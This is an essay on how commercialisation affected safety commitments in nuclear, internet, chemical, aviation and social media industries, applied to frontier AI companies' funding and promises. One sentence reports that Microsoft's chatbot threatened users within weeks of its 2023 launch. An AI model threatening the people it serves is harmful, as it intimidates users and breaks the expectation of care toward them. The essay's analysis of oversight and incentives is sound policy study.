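# How earlier technologies were commercialised, and what that suggests about the safety of advanced AI

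## What it means for a technology to become commercial

Commercialisation means opening a technology to paying users and to suppliers who seek a profit. Nuclear power, the internet, genetic engineering and social media all became commercial in the past eighty years. Each began with promises or rules to protect the public, and each ended up controlled by companies that had to make money. Only some of those protections lasted. The companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made similar promises while raising very large sums from investors. Knowing what made earlier protections last helps us judge how long these promises are likely to last.

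### Commercialisation and privatisation

A useful definition of commercialisation comes from the early internet. In the late 1980s, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) helped to pay for NSFNET, a high-speed "backbone" that connected university networks across the country. In March 1990, Harvard's Kennedy School held a workshop on opening the internet to business, where Stephen Wolff, who directed NSF's networking division, distinguished commercialisation from privatisation. According to *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990), he defined commercialisation as permitting commercial users and providers to use internet facilities and services, and privatisation as ending the federal government's role in providing or subsidising them.

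Commercialisation and privatisation can each happen without the other, and NSFNET in 1990 was partly an example of both cases. There was commerce without privatisation because a start-up called Performance Systems International was already selling internet connections on the East and West Coasts and using the backbone free of charge, at the expense of NSF and its partners. Private firms owned the physical circuits and usually managed the networks that ran over them, and NSF contributed less than $3 million of the backbone's annual cost of about $10 million. But NSF's rules still confined the backbone to research and scholarship, so to that extent the network was private without being commercial.

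Wolff (1992) later changed the second definition. *Billing philosophy*, a message to an internet mailing list, described privatisation as users buying network services from private providers in an open market, instead of the government buying on their behalf. The source of the users' money did not matter, so a university that spent a federal grant on a private carrier would have a privatised network. The 1990 definition is more useful for questions of safety, because a government that still pays can still attach conditions to its money.

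The leading AI companies were private from the start, so their history involves commercialisation but hardly any privatisation. Their founders, rather than a public agency, wrote most of the early promises.

### What holds a commitment in place

A public-interest commitment is a promise, company rule, contract term or law that protects people other than the owners. Much of its value depends on who can cancel it and what they would lose by doing so.

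| What enforces the commitment | Who can revoke it | What revoking it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A public pledge | The company's leaders, at any time | Reputation with staff, customers and the press |
| A company's charter or ownership | Directors and the holders of voting shares | A formal vote, and sometimes a lawsuit or talks with state officials |
| A contract or funding condition | Both parties together, or a funder that kept the right to change its terms | Little for the funder; a recipient that walks away loses the money or the service |
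| An industry body | Member firms, by changing the code or leaving | Standing with other firms, and perhaps a harsher law |
| A statute with a regulator | The legislature | A public vote, and a fight with the people whom the law protects |

Pledges are the easiest to drop, and their wording often makes dropping them easier. In a March announcement, OpenAI (2019), which later made ChatGPT, said it would do the most good by working only on new AI techniques, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. But the sentence about products began with "Today", and the plan to delay earning a return was only a hope, so neither was binding. OpenAI now sells AI services on a vast scale, and the sentence about products gave outsiders no way to prevent this.

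A charter is firmer because changing it takes a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, describes the company, which makes the Claude models, as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

NSF made its acceptable use policy a condition of its funding for the backbone. From 1988 to mid-1990, a draft policy limited traffic to "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In June 1990, NSF issued an interim version whose new purpose was to support research and education in and among American academic institutions. The condition depended on NSF continuing to pay. Kahin expected that without federal money, the backbone's other backers, including IBM and the telephone company MCI, would be much less likely to run it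 as a charity and might well try to recover their costs.

Self-regulation is when an industry writes safety rules and enforces them on its own members. The standard worry is that firms will join for the reputation without following the rules. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined a leading case, the Responsible Care programme, which the US chemical manufacturers' association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had worsened over the previous decade, mainly because of the Union Carbide accident in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt codes covering more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets and graded their own progress. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".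 They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. A later article, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, adds that successful programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

Statutes are usually the hardest to revoke, but they can still fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition that requires the industry to have intended the shift and acted to bring it about. They warn that people diagnose capture too readily. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking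 repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only what one interested observer predicted. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Proof of some capture is therefore not enough to justify abolishing the regulator.

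### What counts as survival

A commitment has survived if it still binds the company, still has its original content, and has at some point cost the company something.

People most often leave out the requirement that keeping a commitment must have cost the company something. A company may keep a promise that costs it little for decades, and outsiders will still not know whether it would have behaved the same way without the promise. Responsible Care's pollution code called for ongoing reduction of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Such a firm would have kept its promise without showing whether it would give up a profitable solvent. Young commitments may fail this requirement only because keeping them has not yet been expensive, so it is fairer to call them untested than to count them as failures.

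A commitment can end through a breach, a lawful rewrite or a lapse. A company breaches a commitment when it acts against a rule still in force. A lawful rewrite happens when the people entitled to change the text do so, as NSF did with its policy in 1990. A commitment lapses when its enforcer leaves, for example when a funder stops paying and nobody else applies the terms. The public may lose the same protection in each case, but the remedies differ. Heavier penalties discourage breaches but don't prevent rewrites, which require a harder amendment procedure or an outsider with a veto. Preventing a lapse requires finding a new enforcer before the old one leaves. A thoroughly captured regulator is harder to classify because the statute is unchanged, but it belongs with the lapses because the regulator has effectively stopped enforcing the statute.

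### Costs that fall on other people

Companies need binding commitments partly because they do not bear all the harm they cause. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the traditional example of a polluting factory, whose owner counts the direct costs of production but not the neighbours' medical bills or the lost tourism, and so produces too much. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they cause. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could sometimes bargain to a solution instead, though this requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and good information on both sides.

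Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, applies the idea to AI. Anthropic's prospectus covers the risks to shareholders at length but has little on the risks to everyone else, and Chakravorti wants a second prospectus for the public. Because a prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, the imbalance reflects whose losses the company has to set out and is not in itself a sign of concealment.

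Liability law can push such costs back onto the company by making it pay its victims, but only up to what it owns. A person or firm that cannot pay for the harm it could cause is judgment-proof, and liability beyond its assets does not deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the reasoning in a simple model. Let x be the cost of the care an owner takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, L the harm if one occurs, and y the owner's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

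x + p(x)L.

Under strict liability, where the owner must pay however careful it was, an owner indifferent to risk minimises

x + p(x)y.

Owners take too little care when their assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. Shavell's example is an owner with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent, the expected harm is $1,000 but the owner's expected loss is only $300. A $500 precaution that removed the danger would therefore be worth its cost to society but not to the owner. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it could never lose more than it has. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which lets an owner avoid all liability by taking proper care.

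### The AI companies and their need for capital

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading examples. Training a model takes enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute". *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises about a thousandfold in eight years.

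OpenAI began as a non-profit, but in March 2019, with around 100 employees, it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It set up a "capped-profit" company to offer investors a return, limited for the first round to 100 times their stake. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). By October, in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) was calling the $1 billion petty cash.

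The sums have since grown by orders of magnitude. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Estimates of Anthropic's planned spending differ. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, takes that figure from the prospectus, while the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as showing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Either figure is several times the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by Mowshowitz's count. Mowshowitz also puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion, so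 its need for capital comes more from what it has agreed to buy than from past losses.

Anthropic owes billions of dollars for compute whether or not its revenue holds up, and its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company in that position faces competitive pressure, meaning that it expects to lose customers, staff or capital if it is slower or more expensive than its rivals.

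### Four views

People who study this pressure disagree about what it does to a company's promises, and about whether older technologies are any guide.

- Some hold that competition for profit erodes safety, because a firm that spends time or money on precautions loses ground to one that does not.
- Others hold that public rules decide what survives, so that a protection lasts where a law and a capable regulator stand behind it and seldom lasts elsewhere.
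- A third camp argues that owners can profit from safety, since one bad accident may destroy their investment or turn the public against the whole industry.
- Sceptics of the comparison think AI is too different from reactors, networks, genes and social media for the precedents to guide us.

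## The view that competition for profit erodes safety

Some people expect competition to erode a company's safety promises even when its leaders mean to keep them. They argue that testing a product, training its users and fixing faults all delay the launch, which gives rivals time to win customers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give the example of the Ford Pinto. Ford faced growing competition from imported cars in the 1960s and planned to design and build a new model in only 25 months. It delivered the Pinto ahead of schedule, but with a fuel tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a rear-end collision. People died in the fires, and a jury later found Ford liable.

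Much of the harm that hurrying causes falls on people other than the firm's owners, so firms have little reason to count it. The Bhopal gas leak of 1984 injured up to half a million of Union Carbide's workers and neighbours, besides those it killed. Investigators found that the company had neglected maintenance and staff training to save money as profits fell.

A careful firm therefore risks losing business to a careless one. Its managers might gladly slow down if everybody did, but if they slow down alone, the careless firm takes their customers and the public is no safer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI companies to face the same choice. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today". Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry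 about "things that can be fixed later". Within weeks of the launch, the company's chatbot had threatened users. The remarks are good evidence that executives felt rushed, though a chatbot's threats are a small harm compared with a fire or a gas leak.

### Two firms sharing a market

An invented example shows how the pressure works. Two firms share a market worth 100, and each chooses to be fast or careful. If they make the same choice, each earns 50. Otherwise, the fast firm earns 80 and the careful firm 20. A fast firm has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident, and a careful firm has a 1 per cent chance. An accident costs the firm that causes it 200, so the expected cost of accidents is 10 for a fast firm and 2 for a careful one. The table shows each firm's expected earnings after that cost.

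| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is fast | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Firm is careful | 50 − 2 = 48 | 20 − 2 = 18 |

Each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 48 if the rival is careful, and 40 instead of 18 if the rival goes fast. Both firms therefore go fast and get 40 each, although they would each get 48 if both were careful. Hendrycks and colleagues call situations like this collective action problems, in which each decision is rational for the person who makes it but the group suffers. Both firms would gain from a rule that forced them to be careful.

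How much would an accident have to cost before a firm chose care without such a rule? Going fast always brings in 30 more in revenue (80 instead of 50, or 50 instead of 20), and it raises the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points. If an accident costs the firm C, care is the better choice when

0.04C > 30, or C > 750.

A judgment-proof firm may never reach that threshold. If the firm has assets of 500, going fast adds at most 0.04 × 500 = 20 to its expected losses, less than the 30 it gains. As with Shavell's owner, larger court awards would not change the firm's choice.

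The result depends heavily on how much customers reward speed. If the revenue split were 60–40 instead of 80–20, a firm would gain only 10 from speed, the threshold would fall to 250, and the firm with assets of 500 would choose care. The example also assumes that customers stay with a firm after an accident and that the firms choose only once. Real firms that watch each other for years may learn to match each other's caution. The argument is strongest where the first firm to launch takes most of the customers and the worst accident would cost more than the firm owns.

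### How organisations drift without deciding to

The firms in the example know the odds and gamble on them. Scholars call such a decision-maker an "amoral calculator". The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, instead found a normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a breach of safety rules because it has not yet caused a disaster.

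Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) retell the Challenger disaster in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had seen for years that the O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were eroding, and they recorded the damage openly. But each shuttle that came home safely made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

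Barkett and colleagues identify four drivers of this drift. The first is production pressure, which makes safety checks look like obstacles. NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times, and people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe, whereas earlier someone had to prove that it was safe. Another driver is false assurance from prior success, or treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. This is a mistake because an organisation that takes a 2 per cent risk of disaster on each launch still has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of completing 20 launches safely.

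The third driver is structural secrecy. Large organisations divide up their work and pass information through layers of managers, so a warning may never reach anyone with the authority to act on it, even if nobody deliberately conceals it. Barkett and colleagues give the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example. The last driver is the erosion of independent oversight. As a regulator and an industry get used to working together, the regulator stops doing its own checks.

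False assurance also changes the calculation in the two-firm example. Suppose managers believe that going fast carries a 1.5 per cent chance of an accident, when the true figure is 5 per cent. They then think it adds half a percentage point of risk rather than four, so an accident would have to cost them 6,000, rather than 750, before they chose care. Heavier penalties therefore do little to deter managers who underestimate the risk.

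The *Challenger* disaster is hard to blame on profit, because NASA was a government agency. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Governments run some of those services in many countries. Commercial competition is therefore one of several sources of production pressure, and public ownership would not by itself remove the problem. But competition makes the pressure harder to escape, because a firm that relaxes its own deadlines still faces rivals that may not relax theirs.

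### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's development of the 737 MAX airliner is the best-documented recent case of a company under this kind of pressure. Much of what follows comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a family of aircraft with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. The next month, James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on its existing 737. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, rang Boeing's chief executive to say that the airline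 was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

The new engines were larger, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS relied on only one of them, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

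Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million for Southwest Airlines if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required that training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and nearly $400 million or more if Southwest used all its options.

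In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

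The FAA knew so little partly because it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees known as "authorized representatives". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015, one representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the design. In a company survey the following year, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

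The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the aircraft's MCAS software on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

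Boeing's staff were working under commercial pressure. Senior managers kept a "countdown clock" in their conference room to mark the programme's deadlines. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, testified that he had warned the 737's general manager about safety problems and had said that the military would halt production over such problems. By Pierson's account, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization".

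It is harder to say whether Boeing calculated the risk or drifted into it. The plan to play down MCAS looks like calculation. But the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had called the result catastrophic. If so, structural secrecy had left him unable to weigh the risk.

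The sums involved also suggest that Boeing misjudged the danger. By early 2020, the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion. The Southwest clause was worth at most about $400 million, so if that clause were the only gain, avoiding simulator training made financial sense only if the chance of such a loss was below about 2 per cent. Boeing took too little care even though it could pay for a disaster on this scale and so was not judgment-proof.

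Boeing was still facing legal action over the crashes in 2026. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reported that the company had admitted full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer killed in that crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The criminal case had ended without a trial. Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, explains that a judge dropped it at the Justice Department's request but made clear that he disagreed.

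The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to the aviation news site AVweb, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The committee went further and blamed regulatory capture. It had evidence from FAA officials that their managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. That is closer to Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture than friendliness between Boeing and the FAA would be.

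### Airline safety after deregulation

The Pinto, Bhopal, *Challenger* and the MAX are weak evidence about how often competition leads to disaster, because researchers chose them knowing how they ended and left out companies that faced the same pressure without an accident. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the drift works, not how often it ends in failure. A better test would compare an industry before and after competition increased, and US airlines come close to providing one.

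The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 gave airlines more freedom to enter the market (Moses and Savage, 1988) and to set their own fares. Critics predicted that airlines would cut corners and that passengers would die. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supports deregulation, counts 46 fatal accidents involving US carriers in the 1970s, 30 in the 1990s and nine in a later ten-year period (*Airline Safety Soars to New Heights*).

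These counts understate the improvement, since Americans were flying much more. Accidents per million departures fell from 6.5 in the eleven years up to 1978 to 3.5 in the eleven years after. But accident rates had been falling for decades, so the later period could look better even if deregulation had slowed progress. The jet accident rate fell steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, then levelled off after 1980, mainly because safety technology was no longer changing much.

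Economists therefore compared the later record with the earlier trend. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found no decline in safety after deregulation, and weak evidence that accident rates had improved relative to the trend under regulation. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Rose calculated the trend in accidents from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1986, and the actual rates were close to the line or slightly below it. The article's author and the economist William Shughart had also examined deaths per billion passenger miles between 1964 and 1986, and found no sign of harm. A trend line cannot rule out that better aircraft hid some erosion of safety, but the large rise in deaths that critics had predicted did not happen.

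The remaining dispute is about why competition did so little visible harm. Supporters of deregulation take the record as evidence that competing firms can be safe. People who expect competition to erode safety can reply that Congress never deregulated safety. Another Cato Institute article also states that the law changed only fares and entry, that federal safety standards did not ease, and that the FAA kept its mandate. Airlines were therefore like the two firms under a rule that forces both to be careful. They could compete on price but could not legally save money by dropping below the FAA's standards.

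Airline crashes are also hard to hide. They lead the news, and US accident investigators, who are independent of both the FAA and the industry, publish their findings in full. A crash kills the airline's own customers and destroys its property, so the airline bears more of the harm than a chemical plant does when it poisons its neighbours, and passengers can switch to a competitor.

This reply is persuasive, but it leaves the critics with a narrower claim, that competition would erode safety mainly where regulators are weak, or where the harm is hidden or falls on outsiders. The airline record cannot prove even this, because regulation, publicity and better technology were all present and nobody can observe the same airlines without them. The MAX offers some support for the narrower claim. It came from the same industry under the same regulator, but the FAA had left much of the checking to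 the manufacturer, and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

In this respect, AI companies resemble Boeing more than they resemble the airlines. Barkett and colleagues point out that the companies define, run and enforce their own safety tests, and that the expertise needed to check the results builds up inside the companies. They also acknowledge that people in AI safety are much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were, and that signs consistent with drift don't prove it. A company that rewrites its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at the timing of many such revisions. If the revisions tend to follow new safety findings, the companies are probably learning, but if they tend to follow rivals' moves, normalisation is the likelier explanation.

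## Social media: advertising, growth and late liability

People who expect competition to erode safety rely more on social media than on any other historical case. Social media companies faced no US safety standards comparable to those for airlines, and the harm that critics allege, mainly anxiety and depression among teenagers, develops slowly and has many possible causes. If competition does the most damage where regulators are weak and harm is hard to see, social media should show evidence of that damage.

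### How attention becomes revenue

Advertisers, not users, pay for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. A platform's advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

users × hours per user × advertisements per hour × average price of an advertisement.

The number of users stops growing once most people who want an account have one, and showing more advertisements per hour drives people away. Product designers have the most influence over how many hours people spend on the product. Arturo Béjar is a former engineering director at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and was called Facebook until 2021. He told a federal court in August 2026 that the company earns nothing from people once they put its products down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

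The hours depend largely on a ranking algorithm, the software that chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. For every candidate post, it estimates the probability p that the user will take some action, such as liking or commenting. It multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds the results:

score = (w_like × p_like) + (w_comment × p_comment) + …

The company can learn the probabilities from data by checking its predictions against what users did, but data can't determine how many likes a comment is worth. Someone has to choose those weights, so the algorithm's target is a business decision.

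In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". According to *The Facebook Files*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal series that drew on leaked documents, the new formula gave a like one point and a substantial comment 30. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it, but a 4 per cent chance of liking a political insult and a 5 per cent chance of commenting on that. If likes and comments count equally, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to the insult's 0.09. Under the 2018 weights, the insult ranks higher, with 1.54 to the photo's 0.40. Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was spreading angry content, and the Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted some of their proposed remedies because they might reduce interactions.

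Facebook had mixed motives for the change. Zuckerberg had said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. But the leaked documents also showed a commercial motive, because comments had been falling and staff feared that users would eventually drift away. Safer settings did not always reduce user activity. According to the Washington Post, when Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

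### WhatsApp's promise

For years the messaging service WhatsApp was the best-known exception to the advertising model. Jan Koum and Brian Acton, two former Yahoo engineers, founded it in 2009 and charged many of its users about a dollar a year. They warned in a 2012 company blog post, *Why we don't sell ads*, that "when advertising is involved you the user are the product".

Facebook agreed in February 2014 to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion. WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum assured users that they could still count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication", and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that he did not think advertising was the right way to make money from messaging. Users could not enforce either statement. The founders had firmer protection. Koum's co-founder, Brian Acton, told Forbes in 2018 that their contract let them collect all their remaining shares at once if Facebook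 began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. This clause could have made advertising expensive for Facebook, but the shares would have gone to the two founders, who were also free to leave.

WhatsApp dropped its subscription fee in January 2016, which left it with almost no revenue of its own. That August it began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's advertising. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it, during its review of the purchase, about whether Facebook could match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. Acton proposed charging heavy users a small fee for messages. By his account Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied, "It won't scale." Acton left in 2017, giving up about $850 million in shares, and Koum announced his own departure the following spring. Facebook planned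 advertisements for Status, a feature for posts that vanish after a day, but shelved the plan in early 2020. Meta introduced the advertisements in June 2025.

Meta kept the pledge for eleven years after the sale, giving up whatever it could have earned from advertising in that time. Part of the pledge survives, because Meta keeps advertisements in a separate tab and out of personal chats, so Koum's exact words of 2014 may still be true. But the founders had rejected advertising altogether, and after they left, nobody who shared that view had any power over the service. The commitment lapsed when they left, and Meta lawfully rewrote it later. Competitive pressure explains little of this, because WhatsApp had more than two billion users and was in no evident danger of losing them to a rival. Meta more likely wanted a return on a very expensive purchase.

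### What Meta knew about teenagers

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, supplied the documents behind the Journal's series. They included a 2019 slide on which Instagram's researchers wrote that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. A later presentation reported the survey result more exactly, with 32 per cent of teenage girls saying that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

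Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had the problem, and that on 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, girls who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt. The first point is a fair correction to the slide. Surveys that ask teenagers to explain their own unhappiness also cannot establish its cause. A company can use them to decide what to study next, and an experiment would have been the natural follow-up. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing court filings, that Meta had begun one in 2020 under the name Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said its method was flawed because participants' expectations could have produced the result.

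After Haugen's disclosures, Meta sharply reduced its internal research and data sharing, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. A company whose studies have been used as evidence against it has a reason to commission fewer of them, so leaks can leave the public knowing less in later years.

At a 2026 trial in Los Angeles, jurors saw a document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. In a separate federal case, the states cited an internal report to Zuckerberg about four million Instagram users under 13.

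George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's teenage well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified about a feature that prompted users to take a break after long scrolling. Teenagers had to switch it on, and only 0.165 per cent of them did. When he raised the figure, he said, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against coming lawsuits. The states also presented evidence that Meta had estimated that hiding the number of "likes" on posts would reduce advertising revenue by 1 per cent, and had then declined to hide them by default. Meta has long maintained that its test of hidden likes was inconclusive about well-being. Even so, a product team weighing an uncertain benefit to teenagers against a loss of revenue it can estimate will usually find it easier to argue for protecting the revenue.

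### How the claims got past Section 230

Until recently, an American who blamed a platform for an injury could seldom get the case before a jury. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Legislators wanted services to be able to remove bad posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed. From 1997, judges read the law broadly and dismissed claims even against services that knew about a harmful post.

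Judges usually dismissed these cases before plaintiffs could demand internal documents. Section 230 therefore protected the companies from damages and kept their research out of court.

Plaintiffs got around Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, by suing over the design of the product. Snapchat once offered a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. The parents of two young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued its maker, Snap, arguing that the filter encouraged speeding. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the case proceed. The judges reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as a manufacturer, whose duty to design a safe product does not depend on what anyone publishes with it.

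Lawyers in the Los Angeles case built on the same idea by attacking infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, repeatedly instructed jurors not to consider content. On 9 June 2026 she refused Meta and Google's request for a new trial, holding that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Meta replied that the theory was an attempt to "improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. The objection has some force, because an endless feed holds people's attention only if its content interests them, and choosing what to show people is close to what a publisher does. Appeals courts have not yet decided whether the distinction between design and content holds for these features.

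### The verdicts and settlement of 2026

The first verdict came on 24 March, when a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect young users from sexual predators. In August, a judge added $567 million for a teenage mental health fund, as KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reported, and ordered changes to the apps. The judge likened Meta's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The comparison recalls the polluting factory, the standard example of an externality. Meta is challenging the judgments.

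The Los Angeles jury decided on 25 March in favour of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram before she was 13. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages, of which Meta had to pay 70 per cent and Google, which owns YouTube, 30 per cent. Jurors then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The $6 million total was trivial for the companies, but more than 3,300 similar suits were pending in California's state courts and 2,600 in federal court there, according to Interaksyon's *Google’s YouTube settles case over social media harm to children*. Meta is appealing, and Google said it would too.

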